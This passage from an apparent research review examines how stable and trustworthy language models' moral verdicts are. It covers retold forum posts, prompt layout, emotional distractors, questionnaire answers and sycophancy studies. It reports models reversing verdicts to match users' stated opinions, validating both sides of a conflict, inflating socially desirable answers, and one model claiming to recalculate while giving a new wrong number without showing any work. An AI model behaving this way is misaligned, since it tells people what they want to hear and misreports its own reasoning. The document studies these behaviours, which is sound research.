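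The comparison slightly favors the models, because three runs have more chances to disagree than two. When three verdicts split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so any two runs would differ on only about two-thirds as many posts, or 2.6% for GPT-4.1 and 8.9% for DeepSeek. By this measure, surface edits had no visible effect on DeepSeek's verdicts but slightly affected GPT-4.1's, even though the two models' flip rates are almost the same.

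Flips were most common on posts where a model's verdicts on the original already varied. They were also much more common when the model had first blamed nobody or everybody than when it had blamed only the other party. Still, 58% of flips changed whether the model blamed the narrator at all.

### How much of the effect is point of view?

The original posts are already in the first person, yet rewriting them in the first person still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrite. Something other than the change in point of view must therefore explain most of the effect.

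One possible explanation is that the prompts asked different questions. For the original posts, the prompt asked whether the poster was "the asshole" and offered the forum's own labels. For the first-person rewrites, it offered labels such as "At_Fault" and "No_One_At_Fault". Many people would say that someone can be at fault without being an asshole. The rewrites also changed the wording of the whole post, whereas the surface edits changed a sentence at most. The six-point gap between the two rewrites is a better estimate of what third-person narration adds, but it is still rough because their labels also differed.

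Two other papers offer suggestive evidence that point of view matters. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models sided with the narrator's reading of an ambiguous social situation in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a difference that could be due to chance. *ABHBench* (2026) changed only whether the prompt cast the model as an android or described the android from outside, keeping the scenario, dialogue, images and choice labels the same. This changed the models' decisions about whether to shoot, but it also turned the model's own decision into someone else's, which is a bigger change than retelling a quarrel from another point of view.

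### The layout of the task

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions, using a sample of 1,200 original and altered posts. In the standard layout, models were told to give a verdict and then an explanation. A second layout reversed that order, and a third moved the instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions for a model. On unaltered posts, putting the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. Across the whole sample, two layouts produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time, averaged over the three possible pairs.

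A model could give the same verdict on repeated runs and still change it when the prompt was laid out differently. GPT-4.1 had the lowest noise floor, at 3.9%, but changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved to the system prompt, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extended reasoning hardly helped, and Claude gave the same verdict in all three layouts 67.8% of the time without it and 69.2% with it.

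The researchers conclude that layout affects verdicts more than anything in the text does. But their sample exaggerates the difference, because they chose equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, based on GPT-4.1's first answers. In the full set, 55.6% of verdicts blamed only the other party, and those were about half as likely as the rest to change between layouts. A random sample would have produced fewer changed verdicts.

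In a fourth layout, the models received only the post, with no instructions. They became far more lenient, and the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Overall, 55% of verdicts changed, but this figure is unreliable because another model sorted the free-text replies into the five verdicts. That model agreed with one human rater on only 48% of replies and with a second on 56%, while the two raters agreed with each other on 68%. Agreement was much higher on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the shift towards leniency is more believable than the 55% figure.

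### When a defence backfires

In one post, the narrator's girlfriend, who often suffers severe anxiety after caffeine, asks for a cup of Earl Grey. The narrator asks if she is sure and tries to talk her out of it, which makes her feel judged. Three of the four models blamed nobody, and the fourth blamed only the girlfriend.

The original story ends with the narrator asking whether it was wrong to question her decision. An altered version replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now called the narrator's behaviour "paternalistic", although the behaviour was the same in both versions.

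Across all the posts, adding a line in which the narrator defended themselves raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. Adding a report that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3 points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as a reason for suspicion. A model that simply favoured the narrator would have blamed the narrator less often after a self-defence.

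But the altered version of the tea story both added a defence and removed the narrator's doubt. Gemini, which wrote these versions, had instructions to remove or replace any line that contradicted the added one. In another post, Gemini deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". The models may have been reacting to the missing doubt or regret rather than to the defence. A version that only deletes the doubtful line would test this.

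### Which changes ought to matter?

Guilt doesn't depend on the weather, so a judge whose verdict reliably changes with the weather is making a mistake. The other changes are harder to judge. Suppose Jenny, who burnt her partner's hand in the sculpture class, writes, "I thought my partner would be safe." A reader can reasonably wonder whether that is true, because Jenny has a motive to say it. If the narrator of a vignette states the same thing about Jenny, the reader is supposed to accept it as fact. A judge who blames Jenny more after reading her own account may therefore have a good reason to do so.

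Several persuasion cues also add evidence. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" suggests that the narrator knew about the problem and could have addressed it, which should increase blame on most theories. Friends who say the narrator overreacted may know things the post leaves out. The narrator's self-defence is weaker evidence, because it may reveal something about their character but can't change whether it was wrong to question the tea.

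Before calling a shift an error, a researcher needs to establish four things:

1. Both versions support the same conclusions about whatever the verdict depends on. For blame, people who read either version should give similar answers about cause, intention, reasons, duty and ability to prevent the harm.
2. The question, labels and layout are identical.
3. The shift is larger than the change from simply repeating the original, counted in the same way.
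4. The shift is larger than the change from a control edit of similar size. For a third-person rewrite, the control could be a full paraphrase that stays in the first person.

The surface edits nearly meet these conditions, but the point-of-view rewrites fail the second condition and have no suitable control. Even a shift that meets all four conditions shows only that at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, not which one.

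The researcher also has to separate a changed verdict from a changed tone. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) compares replies to first- and third-person versions of forum posts. It counts two replies as giving the same verdict if both conclude that the act was wrong, even if only one opens with sympathy.

Comparing models with people can't replace this test. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added consequences, emotions or relationships to moral dilemmas, using variations known to shift people's judgments. Nearly all of the 22 models became more accepting of the rule-breaking action, but the variations that affected them most were not the ones that affected people most. This shows that models and people weigh context differently, but not which of them is mistaken, since a good consequence can be a good reason to break a rule.

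### An unpleasant story beforehand

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used changes that are more clearly irrelevant. Before each moral question, they put a short, unrelated story from a set of ten unpleasant, ten neutral and ten pleasant ones. One unpleasant story describes a foul-smelling drunk grabbing your sleeve at a train station, a neutral one describes brushing your hair after a party, and a pleasant one describes a quiet Saturday breakfast. They also used 30 images, which had similar but weaker effects.

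In one test, four models judged 500 everyday situations as good, acceptable or wrong. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so random variation between runs matters much less. The table shows the average probability of "wrong".

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 47% | 61% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 34% | 47% | 100% |
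| Qwen3 4B | 56% | 35% | 43% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 48% | 52% | 75% |

These effects are very large, and the neutral stories show that extra text alone doesn't explain them. But the way the stories were presented may have contributed. In this test, the story was in the system prompt and continued, "Later, you are asked to evaluate the following scenario." A model could take that as an instruction to play someone who has just had a horrible experience. In another test, Qwen3 4B wrote in its reasoning about how the experience might affect the person's mood and decision, which is a prediction about a character and not a moral judgment.

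The effects were much smaller when the models chose between two actions and one was clearly better. GPT-4.1's average probability of choosing the better action fell only from 100% to 98.6% after an unpleasant story. Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 96% to 66%, but a neutral story also reduced it to 75%, so most of the drop came from adding any story. Without the neutral control, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of emotion. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not consistently help.

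### Adding a feeling to the act

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) gave the narrator an emotion by adding phrases like "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to 4,678 short descriptions of contested acts, such as buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting one. Seven models rated how acceptable the act was in each version on a scale from 1 to 7.

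Qwen3 8B's ratings rose by 1.21 points on average with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. GPT-5.1's rose by only 0.12 and fell by only 0.24, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell slightly with both. In a second set, Saim and Jiang compared reasonable claims, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner "because it's our anniversary", with unreasonable ones, such as expecting him to pay "because I cheated on him". Adding the same emotion to both reversed their order in up to 20% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 3% to 4% for GPT-5.1. The study has no neutral phrase as a control, so it is unclear how many of these reversals the emotion caused.

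An emotion about one's own act may also be relevant to the verdict. Remorse generally raised acceptability even though it is a negative emotion, and relief could lower it. People also often forgive someone who shows remorse. One of the templates began "Out of [emotion]", which gives the narrator a motive, and slapping someone out of anger is a different act from slapping them out of fear.

Saim and Jiang report that people don't show the models' pattern. Four people rated 100 of the acts, and their average rose from 3.82 without an emotion to 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. Four people are too few to show how people in general respond, and the changes in their individual averages with negative emotions ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. They also rated all three versions of each act, so they could have noticed what was changing, whereas the models rated each version separately.

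### Vignettes that point out what matters

These studies all add something to a story whose moral point is already clear. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked whether models can find the point themselves. They describe how ordinary vignettes reveal it by leaving out background details, using loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and ending with an explicit dilemma. Readers also assume that anything a short story mentions must matter.

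In the first experiment, six models and a group of people read 12 published vignettes. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers. The second experiment used 12 new vignettes with neutral language and irrelevant details. In one, Julian has just read a book about octopus intelligence, and his grandmother proudly serves him grilled octopus at her 80th birthday dinner. The story mentions the candles, the silverware and the cocktail glasses, but never says that eating the octopus might be wrong.

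Kilov and colleagues report log-odds, which can be converted into how often judges would prefer a model's list of relevant features to a person's. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this figure fell from 53% with the published vignettes to 41% with the new ones. DeepSeek V3 also went from reliably better than people to reliably worse. GPT-4o's figure was 58% with the published vignettes, but with the new ones it did not differ reliably from people. No model was reliably worse than people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion in either experiment.

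The models' advantage disappeared, but the irrelevant details may not be the cause. The two experiments used different stories and different judges, and the published vignettes may have been in the models' training data. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers for each vignette but used each model's first answer. A direct test would use the same story with and without the irrelevant details.

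Kilov, Guyot and colleagues ran such a test in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), using 1,000 new vignettes and eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They added irrelevant details, the emotional stories from Shaw and colleagues, or unrelated chat histories, and asked the models to list the morally relevant features. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed similar. On a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is identical, lists for the same vignette with and without the additions scored 0.80 to 0.86 on average, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated vignettes.

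This is good evidence that clutter doesn't make current models lose track of a case. It is weaker evidence that they miss nothing, because a list could drop one important feature and still be much closer to the original list than to a list about another case. The study also doesn't report how similar two lists from the same clean vignette are, which would show how much lists vary without added clutter. It used vignettes selected for their high proportion of moral vocabulary, so the original wording still pointed out what mattered, and it is easier to ignore clutter around the word "betrayed" than to notice a betrayal that the story never names.

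Most vignettes for measuring blame deliberately point out the moral feature. Cushman had to state what Jenny believed to vary it, and a reader who overlooked the belief would only have added noise. Such vignettes can show how much weight a model gives to a belief or an outcome that is stated outright, but not whether it would detect the same fact in a long email or a set of accounts.

A researcher can write each case twice to test whether a model notices a clue and how much weight it gives it. One version would say that Jenny knew the heat could burn her partner. The other would mention, among details about the studio, that the teacher had explained that morning how heat travels through metal. After collecting the blame ratings, the researcher would ask in a separate request whether Jenny could have foreseen the burn. If a model's blame rating is lower for the second version and it answers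 that she couldn't have foreseen the burn, it probably missed the clue. If it answers that she could have, it noticed the clue but gave it less weight than the direct statement.

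## Does a model adopt the asker's opinion?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move its answer towards the view or wishes of the person asking. Researchers usually try to hide which answer they hope for, but people who ask a chatbot for advice often don't. Suppose a user describes how Jenny burnt her partner's hand and asks whether she did wrong. The user might add, "I think she did nothing wrong", or object after the model answers, or express no opinion but be Jenny herself. Sycophancy can occur in all three situations, and a model that avoids it in one may still show it in another, so each needs its own test.

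### Replaying a conversation with one line added

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respond to stated opinions and objections. They used 240 short first-person accounts, such as one in which the narrator pours water on an open wound to wash off bacteria. Each model first judged whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. The researchers then replayed this exchange with the model's answer copied exactly, added one line from the user, and asked for a final verdict.

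Some of the added lines state the opposite opinion, such as "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong." Others object without naming a verdict, such as "I don't think your answer is right." A matched control leaves out the user's line and keeps everything else identical. For each case,

effect = (share of replays that reverse the verdict with the line) − (share that reverse it without the line)

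and the effect for a model is the average over all cases. If a model reverses its verdict in 30% of replays with the line and 5% without it, the effect is 25 percentage points. The control serves as the noise floor, as repeated runs did for the retold Reddit posts.

If the replayed verdict is one the model gives only occasionally, the model often returns to its usual verdict whatever the user says. Huang and Zhang therefore mostly replayed the usual verdict, so that a reversal would go against the model's tendency. In the wound case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the action acceptable in all 21 of its first answers. It did so again in the control, but switched to "wrong" when the user was fairly confident that the action was wrong.

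### Opinions and objections sway different models

The table shows the effects of the two lines quoted above on four of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User objects to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

GPT-5-mini would rank as far more sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 in a test that used only opinions, but as less sycophantic in one that used only objections. Across ten models, any two opinions produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.82, as did any two polite objections, at 0.88. The average correlation between an opinion and an objection was −0.01. Huang and Zhang repeated the comparison with 80 new cases and reworded opinions and objections. The two kinds of pressure again ranked the models differently,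 though the difference was smaller.

A more confident user doesn't always have more influence. The effect on Haiku 4.5 was about 36 points when the user only leaned towards the opposite view and 11 when the user was certain. GPT-5-mini moved most when the user was fairly confident, and only Sonnet 5 clearly moved more with each increase in confidence. *SyPS* (2026) also found that the user's manner matters. According to the paper, a test with one neutral prompt may underestimate sycophancy, because real users often express confidence, distress or a wish for validation.

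The asker's opinion had almost no effect on two models. Claude Opus 5 kept its verdicts, and GPT-6 Astra reversed its usual verdict in 2 of 24,000 replays. GPT-6 Astra's stability may partly come from its reasoning, which can't be turned off, whereas nine of the other models ran with little or no reasoning. Reasoning can't explain Opus 5's stability, because Opus 5 ran without it.

### Cases on which the model is divided

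Huang and Zhang used each model's 21 first answers to a case to measure how settled the model was on it. They counted a case as settled if all 21 answers agreed and as close if at least four differed from the majority. Across ten models, the effect of the fairly confident opinion was about 40 points larger on close cases than on settled ones, and the effect of the objection was about 37 points larger.

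The average effect therefore depends heavily on which cases a test includes. Sonnet 5's effect was 91.7 points on its ten close cases and 17.5 on its settled ones. Its overall average of 25.5 is low because most of the 240 cases were settled. On a test with equal numbers of close and settled cases, the average would be about 55. A company that uses Sonnet 5 to advise on difficult disputes would learn little from the overall average.

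Settled cases are numerous enough to account for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. So a model can give the same verdict 21 times in a row and still change it when a user disagrees.

### Pressure pushes answers towards "no"

Many tests collect the final verdict with a yes/no question, and pressure also changes how readily models answer "yes" or "no". Huang and Zhang ended some replays by asking whether the action was wrong and others by asking whether it was acceptable. A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one of these two questions. The models came close to this in the control, but under pressure they more often answered "no" to both. The balance shifted reliably towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and added line, and towards "yes" in 9.

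Suppose a model calls an action acceptable and the user then calls it wrong. A drift towards "no" looks like giving in to the user if the final question is "Was it acceptable?", but like standing firm if it is "Was it wrong?" The largest shift was 26.4 points, for Sonnet 4.6 with a user who was certain. A test that asked only one of the questions would pick up about half of this shift, 13 points. When Sonnet 4.6 answered in its own words, the same statement from the user changed its verdicts by only 5 points, so most of what such a test measured would be the drift towards "no".

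The yes/no format also hides the difference between opinions and objections. With yes/no questions, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about zero to 0.65. Part of this rise probably comes from the shared drift towards "no", because the correlation was only 0.34 on questions where a reversal required a "yes".

### Siding with whoever is asking

When users ask about a conflict they are part of, it is obvious which answer they want, even if they don't state an opinion. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that 11 models affirmed posters on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" in 51% of cases where the human consensus did not. This could be because the models flatter users or because they have more lenient standards than Reddit users.

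In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by giving models each party's account of the same conflict. They took 1,591 posts in which the forum had sided with the poster and used GPT-4o to retell each conflict from the other party's point of view. In one, a daughter refuses to help her mother after the mother tells her "you know nothing". GPT-4o told each of them that she was not at fault. Gemini 1.5 Flash blamed the mother in both versions.

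On average, the 11 models sided with both parties in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. Cheng and colleagues argue that people would endorse only one side, whatever their norms.

This claim is too strong. A model had only two labels, so if it judged that nobody was at fault, it had to clear both parties. A model that tends not to blame anyone would also score high. If it cleared a random 69% of posters, it would clear both parties in 48% of conflicts (0.69 squared) without favouring the asker.

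Results from third-person versions suggest that this concern is justified. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, the share of conflicts in which GPT-4o cleared both parties fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's share went from 67% to 68%. Emotional validation fell much more. The share of conflicts in which both parties received it dropped from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 4% for Llama 3.3 70B. The sympathy therefore depends largely on the user being a party to the conflict, but most of the contradictory verdicts don't, and they may come from leniency or from the models being given only one side of the story. Some models still replied with "you" to other third-person prompts, so the rewriting may not have fully removed the impression that the user was involved. The earlier finding that narrators who defended themselves got slightly harsher verdicts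 also counts against a simple preference for the asker.

*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details. If the mother's version leaves out the insult, a model can clear her without contradicting itself. Keeping only the faithful versions lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. Wang also found a rate of 49% for DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, and 66% for DeepSeek V3, which doesn't.

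### The same model in an app

Most of these studies send their prompts through an API, the interface that software developers use. Ordinary users mostly reach models through apps and websites, where the company may add its own instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared the two routes in spring 2026, using 1,000 of the paired conflicts. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

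| Model | API | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Through the API, DeepSeek looks about four times as sycophantic as ChatGPT, but on the websites they are about equal. The retold stories were the same in both conditions, so details lost in the retelling can't explain the differences. Chance can't explain them either, because repeating the test on the websites gave almost the same rates. Klem and Peters suggest that instructions to be warm and supportive may raise the rates on the websites, but their design couldn't test this, and it wouldn't explain why DeepSeek's rate was lower there than through the API.

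Other tests of sycophancy also give different results about which models are most sycophantic. In Cheng and colleagues' results, Gemini is the least sycophantic model and GPT-4o has high rates, while the results were reversed in an earlier test of agreement with users' factual claims. Sycophancy seems to be several behaviors that don't necessarily occur together, and a single score per model combines them in proportions that depend on the test.

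Training is part of the explanation. In the preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined, the preferred replies to requests for advice validated the user slightly more often than the rejected ones (38% against 33%). But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that much of the validation appears earlier, when developers train a model on example replies. Before that stage, OLMo 3 7B validated 20% of the posters whom the forum had judged at fault, and after it 74%, though the 20% is based on only the small share of replies that were usable. SmolLM3 3B's rate fell from 62% to 52% during the preference training that followed. Validation can be appropriate even when the user was at fault, so these figures don't show where the contradictory verdicts come from.

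A model may also judge an act differently when it isn't talking to the person involved. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' replies to users with the models' independent evaluations of the same acts and opinions. The replies were more agreeable or less committed than the evaluations. A researcher who asks for a rating could therefore get a harsher judgment than the user would.

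### Moral reasons to suit a political identity

A model can also adapt to what it infers about the user from their politics or background. An early study, *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022), showed that models could at least produce reasons to suit a given political identity. Simmons gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT models a scenario, a verdict and a liberal or conservative identity, and had them write a justification. Moral foundations theory predicts that American liberals mainly invoke care and fairness, while conservatives also draw on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Simmons used three dictionaries to count words linked to each concern. Of 60 comparisons between the identities, 49 went in the predicted direction, and the differences in the other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point.

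The prompt fixed the verdict, so only the reasons could change, and a blame scale would not have detected the effect. The study also doesn't show that a model would tailor its reasons without being given an identity to write from.

Other studies have looked at how models respond to information about the user. According to Klem and Peters, Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that some models matched users' views, such as political orientation, in more than 90% of cases. Klem and Peters also cite a 2026 study by Maltbie and Raval in which sycophancy varied with users' apparent demographics and was particularly high for Hispanic personas.

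The replay method would work here too. The added line could be "I'm a conservative" or "I'm a liberal", with the same control as before. Researchers would need to score the verdict and the reasons separately, since a model might tell both users that an act was wrong but tell one that it was disloyal and the other that it was unfair. Giving different reasons wouldn't always be a fault, because a speaker can honestly choose the true reasons that a listener will find most convincing. It would be a problem if the model told each user that the reasons it gave them were its own main reasons.

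### Looking good on a questionnaire

When a researcher sends a model a questionnaire, the model may likewise give answers that the researcher would approve of. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues reported that models recognise personality questionnaires as tests and shift their answers towards socially desirable traits. Moral questionnaires could have the same problem.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested whether a different response format helps. They gave nine models 50 invented personas with known personality traits. Each model answered as each persona twice, once honestly and once with instructions to make a really good impression. In one format, the models rated 60 statements about themselves from 1 to 7. In the other, the same statements came in 30 pairs, and the models chose the more accurate statement in each pair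 and rated how much more accurate it was.

The researchers chose pairs that were almost equally flattering but concerned different traits. A pair might set being well organised against being kind, so either choice would make the model look about equally good. The instruction to impress reliably shifted all five traits in all nine models when they gave ordinary ratings, but only 4 of those 45 effects were reliable with matched pairs.

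Scores from the pairs matched the personas' true traits somewhat less closely, though they were based on half as many answers. A format that produced random answers would also have reduced the effect of faking, but most models' scores still correlated with the true traits at 0.5 or more. Okada and colleagues told the models to make a good impression, so their results show how far the answers can shift on request but don't show how much models shift them unprompted.

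Morality researchers could borrow the idea by offering equally respectable answers. A model asked about a friend's fraud could choose between "I would report it out of fairness to the victims" and "I would first urge my friend to confess," instead of rating how wrong it is to conceal the fraud. The choice would show which consideration the model puts first but not how wrong it would rate fraud, so matched options can't replace a wrongness scale.

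### When is it reasonable to give way?

A good judge is willing to reconsider, because moral questions often have no certain answer and a user's disagreement is some evidence that the first verdict was mistaken. Suppose a model is 55% confident that an act was acceptable, and a user who is right 60% of the time calls it wrong. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 45%, which reverses the verdict. If the model had started at 95%, its confidence should fall only to 93%. On this view, we should expect a user's opinion to have a large effect on a reasonable judge's verdicts in close cases.

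Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, defend a version of this reply. Eight models rated 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then read an argument for a different rating. They moved 30% to 50% of the way towards that rating when it was one or two points from their own, but only 7% to 24% of the way when it was four or more points away. Other experiments varied who was said to hold the view, and the models were more influenced by views presented as their own earlier answers. A wish to please the user can't explain that result. Wang and Koch conclude that sycophancy is one part of a broader process of revising judgments, which resembles how people respond to social influence. The resemblance doesn't make each revision reasonable, since people also give in to groups that are wrong.

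Several of Huang and Zhang's results are hard to defend as reasonable revision. With only two possible verdicts, "I don't think your answer is right" gives a model almost the same information as "I lean toward thinking this was wrong, though I'm not certain." A judge who treated disagreement as evidence would give the two lines similar weight, but the objection had an effect of about 5 points on GPT-5-mini and the hesitant opinion about 25. It is also unclear why Haiku 4.5 should defer more to a hesitant user than to a certain one. The effect on Sonnet 5 in settled cases, 17.5 points, is large for a remark that contains no argument.

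In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models change their answers more readily when the user is right. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when the pressure favoured the right one, and abandoned 32% of their right answers when it favoured the wrong one. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. They conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

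But before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing between two options would produce. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, pressure towards the label and pressure away from it will almost inevitably produce equal rates. Even GPT-4o scored 48.6%, so there may have been a problem with the items or their conversion to two options. Most of the models were also older or small.

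Correcting an error is easier to distinguish from giving in when the task is arithmetic. Huang and Zhang also had six models work out whether a number would end up above or below a threshold after many steps, and then disputed the answer. Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies in the control, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite lines, and most of those replies reached the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated a fairly confident opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. In one conversation it said it would recalculate, then gave a new wrong number without showing any calculation. A reversal rate would count Sonnet 4.6 correcting its errors and Haiku 4.5 giving in as the same behaviour.

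A moral vignette has no answer key, but a test can compare how a model responds when the user gives a reason and when the user only states an opinion. In some runs the user says, "She did nothing wrong, because the teacher had told her this metal stays cool," which adds a fact that bears on Jenny's blame. In others the user just says, "I'm certain she did nothing wrong." If the model revises its verdict about as often after the bare opinion as after the reason, it is responding to the user's opinion more than to the facts of the case.

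## Do a model's ratings agree with its other answers and its conduct?

A model may rate cheating as very wrong however a researcher words the question, but that rating may have no connection with anything else the model writes or does. To look for a connection, researchers have compared models' ratings with their general principles, their choices between two wrongs, their internal processing and their behaviour as agents.

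### Do the ratings repeat?

If a model's ratings change from one hour to the next, they can't consistently agree with its other answers or its conduct. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave six models 90 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes five times within five hours, in a different order each time. The table shows the reliability of the wrongness ratings, where 1 means the model rated the vignettes identically every time.

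| Model | All vignettes, one round | All vignettes, average of five rounds | Loyalty, one round | Sanctity, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Grok 3 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The first two columns describe the same answers. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so if one round has reliability r, the average of five rounds has reliability 5r/(1 + 4r). For GPT-4 this gives 3.84/4.07, or 0.94. A researcher who asks each question once should therefore quote the lower, single-round figure.

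The loyalty ratings are much less reliable, partly because the models gave most disloyal acts similar, low ratings. Reliability depends on how much ratings differ between vignettes relative to how much they differ between rounds, so the same amount of noise lowers it more when the vignettes have similar ratings. One round of Gemini's loyalty ratings could correlate with a perfectly measured criterion at no more than √0.05, or about 0.22.

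These figures may be somewhat too high, because the prompt told the models that their answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning. Five hours is also too short to show whether a model's ratings stay the same after an update.

### General principles and concrete cases

If someone says that fairness matters a great deal, we expect them to condemn a student who copies in an exam. Psychologists measure such general principles with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, published in 2011. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong, such as "Whether or not someone acted unfairly". In the second, they rate how far they agree with statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being." The questionnaire has 30 scored items, six for each of the five moral foundations other than liberty, and respondents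 answer each on a scale from 0 to 5. Two further items are included to catch careless respondents, such as one on whether being good at maths is morally relevant.

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, tested whether models' answers to this questionnaire predict their ratings of 68 of the vignettes. They used 2023 versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model completed the questionnaire and rated the vignettes in one conversation, 100 times in each order, and the researchers treated each conversation as a participant. Removing invalid answers left 189 conversations for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. The researchers used the five questionnaire scores to predict the average vignette rating for each foundation. The table gives the range across foundations. The correlations are the square roots of the shares and describe how closely the predicted ratings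 matched the actual ones.

| Respondents | Variation in vignette ratings explained | As a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| People, in the original study of the vignettes | 17% to 38% | 0.41 to 0.62 |
| Claude 2.1 | 4% to 10% | 0.19 to 0.32 |
| GPT-4 | 1% to 6% | 0.09 to 0.24 |

With samples of this size, five scores unrelated to the verdicts would explain about 3% of the variation by chance, so the researchers could learn almost nothing about GPT-4's verdicts from the questionnaire. In people, the score for each foundation also predicted ratings of violations of that foundation. For GPT-4, this was true only of loyalty. Claude's sanctity score predicted its ratings for every foundation, which looks more like general strictness than a concern with sanctity.

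Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, but their design can't establish that. The human correlations exist because people differ. Someone who cares more about authority than their neighbour also tends to condemn disobedience more. The 189 conversations with GPT-4 all came from one model, and they differed mainly because it picks words partly at random. If GPT-4 had called fairness extremely relevant and cheating extremely wrong in every conversation, its answers would have agreed perfectly, but the regression could not have detected that agreement because the answers didn't vary.

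Within each instrument, a conversation in which GPT-4 rated one item high tended to have high ratings for other items about the same foundation. On a standard measure of this consistency, GPT-4 scored 0.81 on the questionnaire and 0.72 on the vignettes, compared with 0.74 and 0.87 for people. But the model wrote its answers to each part as a single list of numbers, and a list that started high may have stayed high for that reason.

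### Newer models and other questionnaires

A better design compares different models, or compares a model's whole profile of values with its whole profile of choices. Jung and colleagues compared 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. They tested whether the models' questionnaire scores matched their advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to an authority figure. GPT-4o scored whether the advice upheld each moral foundation. If the questionnaire is valid for models, those that score higher on authority should more often advise deference. But the correlations between scores and advice were negative or only weakly positive.

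One model could not do the advice task, which left 16. With so few models, a true correlation of zero could easily produce an observed correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and +0.5, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. It gives stronger evidence that the response form is a problem, because most models changed many of their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

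The questionnaires did agree with each other. Models with higher authority scores also scored higher on a test of benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure but need men's protection (correlation 0.43). Studies have found the same link in people. Agreement between two questionnaires is therefore weak evidence that either one predicts what a model will write when a user asks for help.

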